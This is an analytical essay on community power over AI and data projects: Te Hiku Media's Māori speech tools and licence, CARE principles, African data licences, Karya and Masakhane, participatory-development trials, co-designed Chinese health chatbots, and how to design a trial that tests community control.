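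Speech recognition software learns from recordings paired with exact transcripts. Te Hiku wanted to build software to help transcribers, who were scarce, without first needing them to transcribe recordings. Peter-Lucas Jones, who runs the station, and his colleagues Keoni Mahelona and Suzanne Duncan therefore started with the text. They prepared sentences covering all the sounds of the language and asked people to read them aloud, which even beginners could do. In 2018 they offered $5,000 to the community group that sent in the most recordings. Canoe teams and dance troupes competed, and in ten days about 2,500 people made some 200,000 recordings, or 310 hours of speech. Te Hiku promised that it would act as guardian of the recordings and that people would still own their audio.

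The first model, based on open-source software from the Mozilla Foundation, was 86 percent accurate. Te Hiku later trained another from scratch because many Māori switch between te reo and English in conversation. The second model is now 92 percent accurate in te reo and 82 percent accurate in mixed speech, according to *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026).

Te Hiku also wrote its own test. Duncan, Leoni and colleagues (2024), in *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, examined the Māori part of FLEURS, a test that developers use to compare speech models in many languages. Its sentences came from Wikipedia, and a translator had described heavy traffic with a word for physical or emotional weight. The recordings seemed to include only four speakers, two of whom pronounced the language poorly. A model could therefore score well on FLEURS by learning to handle poorly translated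 and mispronounced Māori. The most important part of Te Hiku's test uses four native speakers born before 1930, who learned the language with little influence from English. Other parts cover younger speakers, New Zealand English and mixed speech.

The station thus chose the aim, the tool, the data and the measure of success, and it also decided what to launch. For example, it experimented with an artificial Māori voice but did not release it because the quality was not good enough. The station runs its own platform, so it can change or withdraw its tools.

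### The offers it turned down

Jones and Mahelona could have put the station's archive on YouTube or Facebook for free. They built a website instead, because Google's terms let it create new works from what people upload, which may include training commercial AI. Companies including Duolingo, which makes language-learning apps, later sought te reo data from Māori speakers. Te Hiku refused to hand over its recordings, and Mahelona compared the companies' efforts to "taking our land and selling it back to us".

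Te Hiku also spoke out against Lionbridge, an American company that wanted to pay Māori speakers for recordings. Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori writer on technology, admires Te Hiku's work but thought the station had a conflict of interest, and argues that no person or iwi owns te reo. His objection is fair, because although Te Hiku can refuse to sell its archive, the five tribes of the Far North have no authority over a speaker from another tribe who wants to earn money by reading sentences aloud.

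### What the licence permits and forbids

Te Hiku calls its licence a Kaitiakitanga licence, after the Māori word for guardianship. Unlike an owner, who may sell a thing to anyone, a guardian has to look after it for the people it came from. Under the licence, any benefit from the data must go back to those people.

Outsiders can use Te Hiku's tools if they sign a legally binding agreement. An education company, for example, has worked with it on an app for practising pronunciation. Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, lists what users of the main speech service may not do with it:

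- carry out surveillance or tracking
- build collections of Māori text or speech
- mine Māori data
- do anything else that conflicts with the principles of Māori data sovereignty

The last item is so broad that a developer may have to ask Te Hiku what it covers. *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (Mahelona, 2022) adds discrimination and persecution to the forbidden uses.

Under Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, people who send recordings for transcription remain the guardians of those recordings and decide whether Te Hiku may use them to improve the service. But under the terms of Rongo, Te Hiku's pronunciation app, Te Hiku becomes the guardian of what learners share and may use it to improve its models.

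Te Hiku explains in the licence why it doesn't publish everything. Most Indigenous people lack the money and equipment to benefit from free data, so a rich company would gain much more from it than they would.

The station's strongest means of enforcement is to cut off anyone who breaks the rules, which it can do without going to court because its tools run on its own platform. It can also sue a user who signed the agreement, although suing a company abroad is slow and expensive. Neither method works against a stranger who copies recordings from the internet without signing anything. Copyright may protect a particular recording but not a language. Kukutai notes that New Zealand has no law on Māori data sovereignty and that its Privacy Act doesn't recognise collective privacy. In 2022 the Pulitzer Center reported that no other organisation had yet used the licence and that its enforceability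 was in doubt.

### CARE and open data

The licence is based on data sovereignty, a people's authority over how data about them or from them is collected, stored and used. Katharina Ruckstuhl compares the usual treatment of Indigenous data to *terra nullius*, the colonial fiction that land belonged to nobody and was free to take. Amber Craig, a Māori technologist, made a similar comparison at a workshop in November 2026, as Hill (2026) reports in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*.

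In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, published four principles for data about Indigenous peoples, known as CARE:

- Collective benefit: the people should gain from the use of their data.
- Authority to control: they should govern how others collect and use it.
- Responsibility: those who use the data should support the people's capacity, languages and ways of life.
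- Ethics: the people's rights and wellbeing should come first at every stage, including later uses.

Scientists who share data usually follow another set of principles, FAIR, which says data should be findable, accessible, interoperable (able to work with other data) and reusable. Unlike CARE, FAIR doesn't address the people the data comes from. A museum that put a tribe's burial songs online with an excellent catalogue and a free licence would follow FAIR very well, but it would violate CARE if the tribe had never agreed. The two sets are compatible because FAIR allows restrictions on access as long as the rules are clear, but they conflict when a funder insists that anyone may download the data for any purpose.

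CARE is not legally binding. Some tribes put similar ideas into practice with digital labels showing where material came from and how its community allows it to be used. Kukutai gives the example of the Passamaquoddy, a tribe in north-eastern North America, whose labels accompany recordings from 1890 in the Library of Congress. Users can ignore the labels, but a librarian or researcher acting in good faith can learn from them what the tribe wants.

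Control can also mean getting data from a government. During the COVID-19 pandemic, tribes used vaccination rates for small neighbourhoods from Te Whata, a Māori data platform, to decide where to send their own vaccination teams.

### Two African licences

If African researchers publish a free dataset in an African language, a large foreign company can use it as easily as a start-up in Lagos can, and the company has far more computing power. Keeping the data private would shut out the start-up as well as the company. African researchers and lawyers have tried to solve this problem with two licences from 2025 that charge some users and not others.

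The Data Science Law Lab at the University of Pretoria developed the Nwulite Obodo licence, whose name is an Igbo phrase about building up the community. Lelapa AI, a South African company, and its research partners created the Esethu framework, which combines a licence with a plan for paying for more data. They tried it on a set of recordings in isiXhosa, a South African language.

| | Nwulite Obodo licence | Esethu framework |
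|---|---|---|
| Who may use the data free of charge? | Users in Africa and other developing countries | African organisations, including businesses |
| Who pays? | Users in richer countries, who must agree to share benefits | Commercial users from outside Africa |
| How do they pay? | In money or in other ways, such as training or equipment | Licence fees |
| Who benefits? | The communities the data came from | Speakers and data workers, because the fees fund new recordings |

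An Indian start-up would probably get the data free under Nwulite Obodo but pay under Esethu. Both licences use geography as a rough guide to wealth, which is sometimes wrong. A rich bank in Johannesburg gets better terms than a Xhosa student who builds an app in London. A multinational might try to get free access through an African subsidiary, and whether it succeeds depends largely on how carefully someone checks who owns the applicant.

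The last row of the table raises the harder question of who should receive the money, since isiXhosa has millions of speakers and no single body that can accept it for all of them. The Esethu framework partly avoids this problem by spending the money on more isiXhosa data, which is useful to speakers in general. But somebody still has to choose the next dataset, and the speakers who recorded sentences for the first one have no vote on it. These licences transfer power over the data and some of the income, but whoever builds the product still controls its aim, success measure and launch.

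### Masakhane's researchers and Karya's workers

Masakhane ("we build together" in isiZulu) gives speakers of African languages power over research on those languages. It began in 2019 as an online network of volunteers who wanted Africans to lead this work. Its members choose the problems, collect the text and judge the results. *Participatory AI* reports that in an early project they built translation systems for more than 30 languages, and that people without formal training made scientific contributions.

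Masakhane therefore sets the aim and the measure of success, which the two licences leave out. But it has published much of its work openly, so it has less control than Te Hiku over how others use that work. Most of its members have the education and internet access to do research, and they may have little idea what a herder would want translated.

Karya, the Indian non-profit whose workers wrote and marked the Samiksha test, starts from people's need for income. It has promised workers at least $5 an hour, many times India's minimum wage, and the proceeds if it resells data they made. Karya's *End of The Year 2025* (2025) reports that it has signed up 134,565 people and paid them $3.2 million in total so far. That is about $24 each, though many had joined recently, and the five workers it profiles had earned between $333 and $3,000. Most people still get only a small amount of well-paid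 work from Karya, not enough to live on.

The right to resale income is worth something only if somebody buys the data again. Nearly 48,000 people contributed to Project Vaani, a huge collection of Indian speech that Karya helped to gather. The partners are making it open source, so few companies will have a reason to pay for it. Free data helps small Indian developers, but the contributors give up possible royalties.

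Karya's clients and funders decide what work there is. They include Microsoft Research, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and India's government. Workers have more influence in some projects than in others. In one that the Gates Foundation supports, 20,000 low-income women helped develop ways of identifying gender bias in six Indian languages. Karya quotes Nasla, a worker in Kerala, as saying that if she led it for a day, she would create more work for housewives who can't leave home. But Karya isn't a workers' cooperative, in which she could put that idea to a vote.

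### Data that companies already have

A community can't use a licence to recall a recording that somebody has already copied. OpenAI trained Whisper, a speech recognition model it released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours of te reo Māori (Chandran, 2023, *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages*). That is more than four times what Te Hiku's volunteers recorded in ten days. Te Hiku's team, quoted in Open University's *Cultural Case Study*, wrote that they had been excited about adapting Whisper until they wondered where its te reo came from. OpenAI did not give the exact sources in its paper. ChatGPT and Claude can also write the standard form of the language fluently.

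Companies have not copied everything, though. According to The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*, Te Hiku's archive holds around 1,000 hours of recordings of te reo speakers, including elders whose dialects are rare online. A licence is most useful for recordings like these, and much less useful for a Wikipedia article or a television broadcast that has been online for years.

### Other people's chips, software and money

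Te Hiku's present model runs on a toolkit from the American chip company NVIDIA, which advertises the connection in *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. The station trains its models on a powerful computer it bought at half price. It could not train a general-purpose model this way, because training one can cost more than a billion dollars, which *Participatory AI* considers out of reach for any community process.

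Depending on a company for a rented service is riskier than depending on it for tools a community can keep. If NVIDIA lost interest in small languages, Te Hiku could continue to use its existing machine and its copy of the open-source toolkit. A cooperative that rents a chatbot through a cloud service could suddenly lose access to it, or find that an update had changed its answers, even if the cooperative owned all its farmers' records.

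Relying on grants also weakens a community's control. Te Hiku's largest AI programme, a seven-year project called Papa Reo, receives money from a New Zealand ministry, according to Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak*. The ministry doesn't own the recordings, but it can decline to renew the grant. Without that money, a community could still veto other people's uses of its data but may be unable to pay for its own projects.

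### Can protection leave a language worse off?

A developer who wants to make a screen reader for blind Māori has to ask for access to Te Hiku's best recordings, which are not free to download. A developer in a hurry may instead use a public dataset such as FLEURS, in which Duncan and colleagues found mistakes. When a community withholds good data, its language online depends more on bad data. Māori text is also scarce. Researchers at the University of Waikato listed the Bible, old newspapers, parliamentary debates and Google Translate output as sources for an experimental Māori language model.

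Te Hiku recognises part of this danger. It writes in *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* that people who withhold knowledge to protect it may keep it from their own descendants, so that nobody passes it on. Jones and Mahelona also accept that they will need to work with large technology companies if they want phones that speak te reo.

Te Hiku's answer is to share its tools without giving away the recordings. The screen reader's developer could sign the licence agreement and use Te Hiku's service for suitable tasks. Te Hiku has also helped smaller peoples. A researcher in the Cook Islands, whose language is related to te reo, started from the Māori data and reached about 70 percent accuracy with only tens of hours of local speech. Sharing on these terms works if the guardian answers requests quickly and approves most uses that help speakers, but if requests go unanswered for a year, the licence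 effectively bans those uses.

It is also unclear how much better off speakers would be if everything were free. Companies already have enough te reo data to serve speakers of its standard form. By contrast, Makah, a language of the Pacific Northwest, has about a dozen speakers, so no company is likely to build a product for them under any licence. The people working on Makah speech recognition are Indigenous technologists encouraged by Te Hiku's example.

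### Small models and shared computers

A community doesn't need a billion-dollar model for every purpose. Te Hiku's speech recogniser has 120 million parameters, the numbers set during training, while the large version of Whisper has 1,550 million. Te Taka Keegan, a professor at the University of Waikato, and his student Kingsley Eng made an artificial voice in the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect from under eight hours of recordings of Ngaringi Katipa, a translator and teacher. Developers usually recommend hundreds of hours. Sixty-eight fluent speakers, some of them Katipa's relatives, then tried to tell the artificial voice from the human one. They were right 65 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

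A chatbot that can answer a farmer's questions is much harder to build from so little data than a synthetic voice, which only reads text aloud. Communities can adapt a large model that someone else has published, but they inherit its flaws. Keegan wants each iwi to eventually have its own language model.

Communities can also share the cost of equipment. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center, a public institution, has released an open voice model for several dialects of Catalan. In New Zealand, the data organisation Te Kāhui Raraunga is setting up a storage network for Māori organisations that is independent of the government's sites (Mathieson, 2026, *Indigenous storage network offers Māori online data sovereignty*). The coalitions that addressed the UN in July 2026 wanted a publicly owned computing facility for the whole world. A public computer still has an owner, so a village would need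 a guaranteed share of its time and a promise that the operator won't keep the village's data.

The Waikato voice combines these arrangements. Google paid for much of the work with an unconditional gift, according to University of Waikato's *A voice for the future* (2025). Keegan has not released the model publicly because he wants Katipa's three iwi to become the model's guardians, and has been discussing this with them. A Wellington company donated a year of web hosting and computing. The software can also run offline, so the iwi could keep the voice on their own computer if nobody renews the donation.

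## Do projects work better when communities have power over them?

If Katipa's three iwi become the guardians of the Waikato voice, they will have power over it whether or not that makes it sound better. Community power might matter for its own sake. That is a moral claim and doesn't depend on results, just as voters keep the vote after electing a bad government. But people who want communities to decide usually also claim that community power improves projects, and researchers can test that.

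Most of the evidence comes from aid projects. In community-driven development, a donor gives a village a grant, and a village committee chooses the projects and manages the money. The World Bank alone had put about $85 billion into participatory projects by 2013, according to *Radical Decentralization* (Casey, 2018), a review of the evidence.

### Village grants in Sierra Leone

Sierra Leone's eleven-year civil war ended in 2002. Scholars have partly blamed the war on corrupt governments and on hereditary chiefs, who served for life and left women and young men out of most decisions. The government then used World Bank money to run GoBifo ("Move Forward" in Krio), a project meant to pay for things that villages needed and to make their decisions more democratic.

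*Reshaping Institutions* (Casey, Glennerster and Miguel, 2012) compares 118 villages randomly assigned to GoBifo with 118 that got nothing from it. Each GoBifo village received $4,667, or about $100 a household. Women and people under 35 had to hold leading positions, and one of the three signatories to the bank account had to be a woman. Project staff spent about a day a week in each village and wanted evidence that women and young people were taking part before releasing more money. Villages chose their own projects, but the district council had to approve their plans.

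About 43 percent of the projects were small public works, such as latrines, school repairs and community centres. Another 26 percent were in farming, 14 percent in livestock or fishing, and 17 percent in skills training and small businesses. The table gives figures for 2009. Each GoBifo figure is the control villages' figure plus the project's estimated effect.

| Share of villages with | Control villages | GoBifo villages |
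|---|---|---|
| A development committee | 46% | 86% |
| A community bank account | 8% | 79% |
| A working latrine | 46% | 67% |
| A working midwife's post | 8% | 25% |
| A working community centre | 3% | 12% |

Households in GoBifo villages also owned more, and the villages had more trade. Little money seems to have gone missing, since villagers confirmed 86.5 percent of the 273 payments the researchers checked with them.

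Power within the villages hardly changed. Before the project, 59 percent of the men who attended a village meeting spoke at it, compared with 29 percent of the women. Afterwards, women in GoBifo villages were no more likely to attend or speak than women in comparison villages. When the researchers offered every village a matching grant for building materials, GoBifo villages were no better at raising their share. Their chiefs kept as much control over the new committees as chiefs in comparison villages had over similar bodies.

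Casey and colleagues combined the outcomes into two indexes, measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the control villages differed from one another. GoBifo raised the index of public works, economic activity and project management by 0.298, but the index of participation, trust and local authority by only 0.028, which could be due to chance. The second effect may have been so small because the project encouraged villages to include women without taking any power from the chiefs. In India, by contrast, the law reserves seats for women on village councils that control public money, and spending has moved towards what women want.

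Casey, Glennerster and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Run Effects of Aid*, went back to all 236 villages in 2016. The gain on the first index was still 0.204, about two-thirds of its earlier size. The gain on the second was 0.059, which is small but unlikely to be due to chance. GoBifo may therefore have changed village institutions slightly after all, although about half of its villages had received a second grant in the meantime. The researchers had also asked Sierra Leonean policymakers to predict the results, and their predictions were too high.

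### Who benefits and what it costs

Casey combines the 2009 results from Sierra Leone with randomised trials in Afghanistan, Liberia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. On average, the projects raised measures of public works by 0.12 standard deviations and measures of economic welfare by 0.055. Sierra Leone's project did best, while the Congolese project had almost no effect on either. Casey concludes that villages can manage small grants effectively and cheaply, even during or soon after a war, but finds little evidence that this gives poor people lasting power.

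These trials can't show that giving villages control caused the gains, because the comparison villages got no grant. A ministry that spent $4,667 per village on latrines and a midwife's post might have done just as well.

Outside money can also change who runs a group. In western Kenya, Mary Kay Gugerty and Michael Kremer found that funding for poor women's groups attracted better-educated women and some men, who moved into leadership positions. In *Localizing Development*, Mansuri and Rao (2013) reviewed many participatory projects and found that participants tend to be richer, better educated and better connected than non-participants. Elite capture was worse in remote and very unequal places. They conclude that participatory projects need strong support from central government and can't make up for a weak state. They also criticise poor monitoring, which makes it hard to learn from failures.

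Capture is not inevitable, as the village meetings in Indonesia showed. In Sierra Leone, GoBifo's benefits were spread fairly evenly within villages, even though the chiefs stayed in charge. A project can therefore spread its benefits widely without sharing power, but poor villagers will still depend on the chief's goodwill next time.

Village control also takes money and time. For every dollar it gave in grants, GoBifo spent about another dollar on training, support and oversight. A widow who spends a day at a committee meeting loses a day in her field. Casey describes participation as a tax on poor people's time, and quotas for the poorest make that tax fall more heavily on them. But people tend to be more satisfied with projects they helped to run, and Casey counts this as a benefit in itself.

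### Changing only who decides

A few experiments come closer to isolating the effect of power because the money was the same for everyone. The economist Benjamin Olken had 49 Indonesian villages choose projects either at meetings of representatives or by a direct vote. The two methods led to broadly similar projects, but villagers were much more satisfied where they had voted. Casey and colleagues cite this as evidence that people value having a say even when it doesn't change the outcome.

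Outside control worked better against corruption in another of Olken's experiments, on Indonesian village roads. Inviting people to the meetings where officials accounted for their spending raised attendance by 40 percent but did not reduce missing money by a similar amount. A higher chance of a government audit reduced missing money by 8 percentage points, Casey reports.

Services have sometimes improved when communities had power over staff. In Kenya, parents on school committees received training and more influence over the hiring and monitoring of teachers. Nepotism fell and children learned more. A programme in India gave communities information about their schools and ways to test children's learning, but the children learned no more than before. The results may differ because the Kenyan parents could act on what they knew, although the programmes also differed in other ways.

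The researchers in Sierra Leone also compared GoBifo with a cheaper approach, in which they identified the most skilled residents and encouraged villages to put them in charge of projects. In 2021 they reported that this helped villages compete for building grants more than GoBifo's years of training in inclusive decision-making did. The skilled managers were villagers themselves, so the result is about which residents should lead and doesn't support control by outsiders.

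### P&P Care

Research on AI has produced nothing comparable yet. Two large Chinese trials published in January 2026 tested chatbots that patients and health workers had helped design.

P&P Care (Population Medicine and Public Health) is a primary-care advice chatbot that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops in Beijing with 36 patients, carers and community health workers. Researchers played patients who struggled to describe their symptoms, while community members played the researchers and designers. Older people said they didn't know how to start a conversation with a chatbot, so the team made videos of 30 seconds or less to show them. The community members voted on what the lessons should contain and came up with two of the measures the team later used to judge conversations. When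 only 4 of 10 people in a mountainous area could finish a consultation, engineers adapted the chatbot to weak networks.

The trial covered 2,113 people in 11 provinces. One group took the video lessons before using the chatbot, and the control group used the same chatbot without the lessons. Assessors read the conversations without knowing which group each person was in, and scored how well each person understood their own health needs. The average score was 2.95 with the lessons and 2.34 without, on a five-point scale.

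The lessons therefore seem to have helped people use the chatbot. The trial doesn't test Li and colleagues' claim that co-design proved "essential", because both groups used the co-designed chatbot. Professional teachers working alone might have made equally good videos. The lessons helped rural people less than urban people (0.53 points against 0.73), although rural areas have the greatest shortage of doctors.

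Li and colleagues also rated the chatbot above doctors, using 110 recorded consultations from rural clinics and urban health centres. They had not randomly assigned patients to those doctors. In 39 percent of the recordings the doctor also examined the patient, for example by listening to their chest, and a transcript captures little of what a doctor learns from an examination.

In *Building a primary care chatbot with people, not for them*, the team describes a "shift in power" and writes that P&P Care "wasn't our chatbot; it was their chatbot". The post says the researchers began by asking community members how existing health chatbots could be useful to them. "The response was polite but clear: it wasn't," but the team went on to build another chatbot.

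Participants had a vote on the lessons and real influence over the design, but neither account describes any power to reject AI, delay the launch or shut down the system. Eight of the 12 patients in the workshops cared more about living with a disease over the long term than about treating each episode, yet the trial's main measure came from a single conversation.

### PreA

Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested PreA, a chatbot that interviews patients before a hospital appointment and writes a report for the specialist with possible diagnoses and suggested tests. A team that included some of the same researchers refined PreA with 120 patients and carers, 36 community health workers, 38 nurses and 15 doctors. The trial involved 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. A third of the patients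 used PreA on their own, a third used it with help from staff, and the control group received usual care. The specialists' reports on the control group gave only each patient's age and sex.

Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes when patients had used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes in the control group. Specialists rated how much the reports helped coordinate care at 3.69 out of 5 with PreA and 1.73 without it. Patients who used PreA also found it easier to communicate with the doctor (3.99 against 3.44).

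Basu (2026) points out in *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions* that nearly any structured report would seem more useful than one with only an age and a sex. Patients knew whether they had used PreA, and specialists could easily tell, which may have affected their ratings. The researchers did not measure whether diagnoses were correct or patients were harmed. Patients also took on some of the work, spending about three and a half minutes with PreA before seeing the doctor. The two steps together took them more than six and a half minutes.

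The people who helped design PreA influenced how the researchers judged it. They said that saving time and coordinating care were critical to getting busy hospitals to adopt the tool. But the design group included both hospital staff and patients, who may want different things. A manager with a full waiting room may welcome a three-minute consultation, while a patient who has travelled all morning may find even four minutes too short.

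Like Agweyu and colleagues' trial of AI Consult, this trial compared a tool with no tool. It shows what happened when patients used this chatbot, but an ordinary chatbot might have saved the specialists just as much time.

Tao and colleagues base their case for co-design on an earlier experiment with 300 simulated patients. They recorded 515 real consultations in rural clinics and urban health centres, then trained a copy of PreA further on the transcripts. Experts scored the original 4.67 out of 5 for diagnosis and the copy 2.47. For ordering tests, the scores were 4.23 and 2.21. The copy gave no diagnosis in 30 percent of cases and failed to suggest needed tests in 39 percent. It also picked up an unfriendly tone from the doctors.

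Rushed doctors skip questions, and a model trained on their records will skip the same questions even though it has time to ask them. A developer who uses local records may therefore mistake the care a community has had to put up with for the care it wants.

However, the experiment doesn't test co-design either. Both versions started as the co-designed model, and the extra training took priority wherever it conflicted with the co-designed instructions. The result shows that the extra training made a good chatbot worse. To find out whether co-design had made it good, the researchers would have needed another version, with instructions that doctors and engineers had written without the community.

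The participants' role in PreA was also advisory. They tested it and suggested changes, and the developers decided what to do. Basu reports that PreA is protected intellectual property and that commercial licensing talks are under way. Neither Basu nor Tao and colleagues mention the patients who helped having any say in those talks or any share of the income.

### A trial that could settle the question

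A better trial would keep everything the same except who decides. In a trial of the invented crop-advice chatbot for maize farmers, every village would start with the same software, budget and number of hours with the engineers. In half the villages, chosen at random, an elected committee would decide what the chatbot covers, who may use the data, when to launch and whether to continue. In the other half, the company and its funder would decide after consulting farmers. Both groups would need the same visits and meetings, because otherwise the villages with committees might do better just from the extra attention.

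Before the random draw, farmers and the funder would agree on the measures. These might include yields, the number of families that had to sell animals after a bad season, harmful advice, and hours spent in meetings. Casey, Glennerster and Miguel similarly agreed with GoBifo's staff in 2005 on what the project was supposed to change. If the results were disappointing, nobody could claim that the project had been aiming at something else. The farmers who negotiate should come from all the villages, since nobody yet knows which will get control. Interviewers should not know which group a village is in.

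The trial would have to be large. Each committee decides for a whole village, so interviewing more farmers in the same village adds little. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect on one outcome, at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of villages needed in each group is roughly:

n = 16 ÷ d²

Here d is the size of the effect, in standard deviations of the village averages. Detecting a large effect of 0.5 would require 64 villages in each group, but detecting an effect of 0.2 would require 400 in each, or 800 in all. GoBifo's researchers had 236 villages. Combining several outcomes into an index, as they did, can reduce the number needed.

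Researchers would also have to check that the committees actually made the decisions. GoBifo set up committees and bank accounts in most of its villages without reducing the chiefs' control. Researchers could count how often a committee overruled the engineers, and note whether the same few families did all the talking.

If every village gets the same tool, farmers who would rather hire an adviser than have a chatbot can't do so, and their power may matter most in choosing the tool. A third group of villages could instead receive the same budget to spend as they liked. Some villages might refuse to enter a draw that could leave the company in charge, so the trial could miss those that care most about control.

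If farmers' control produced better results on the agreed measures, even a funder who cared only about results would have a reason to hand over power. If the two groups did about equally well, that funder would choose the cheaper arrangement, while someone who believes farmers have a right to decide would learn that respecting that right had reduced harvests little or not at all. If the company's villages did better, the comparison would show roughly how much less maize was grown under farmers' control, but people could still disagree about whether that control was worth the loss.
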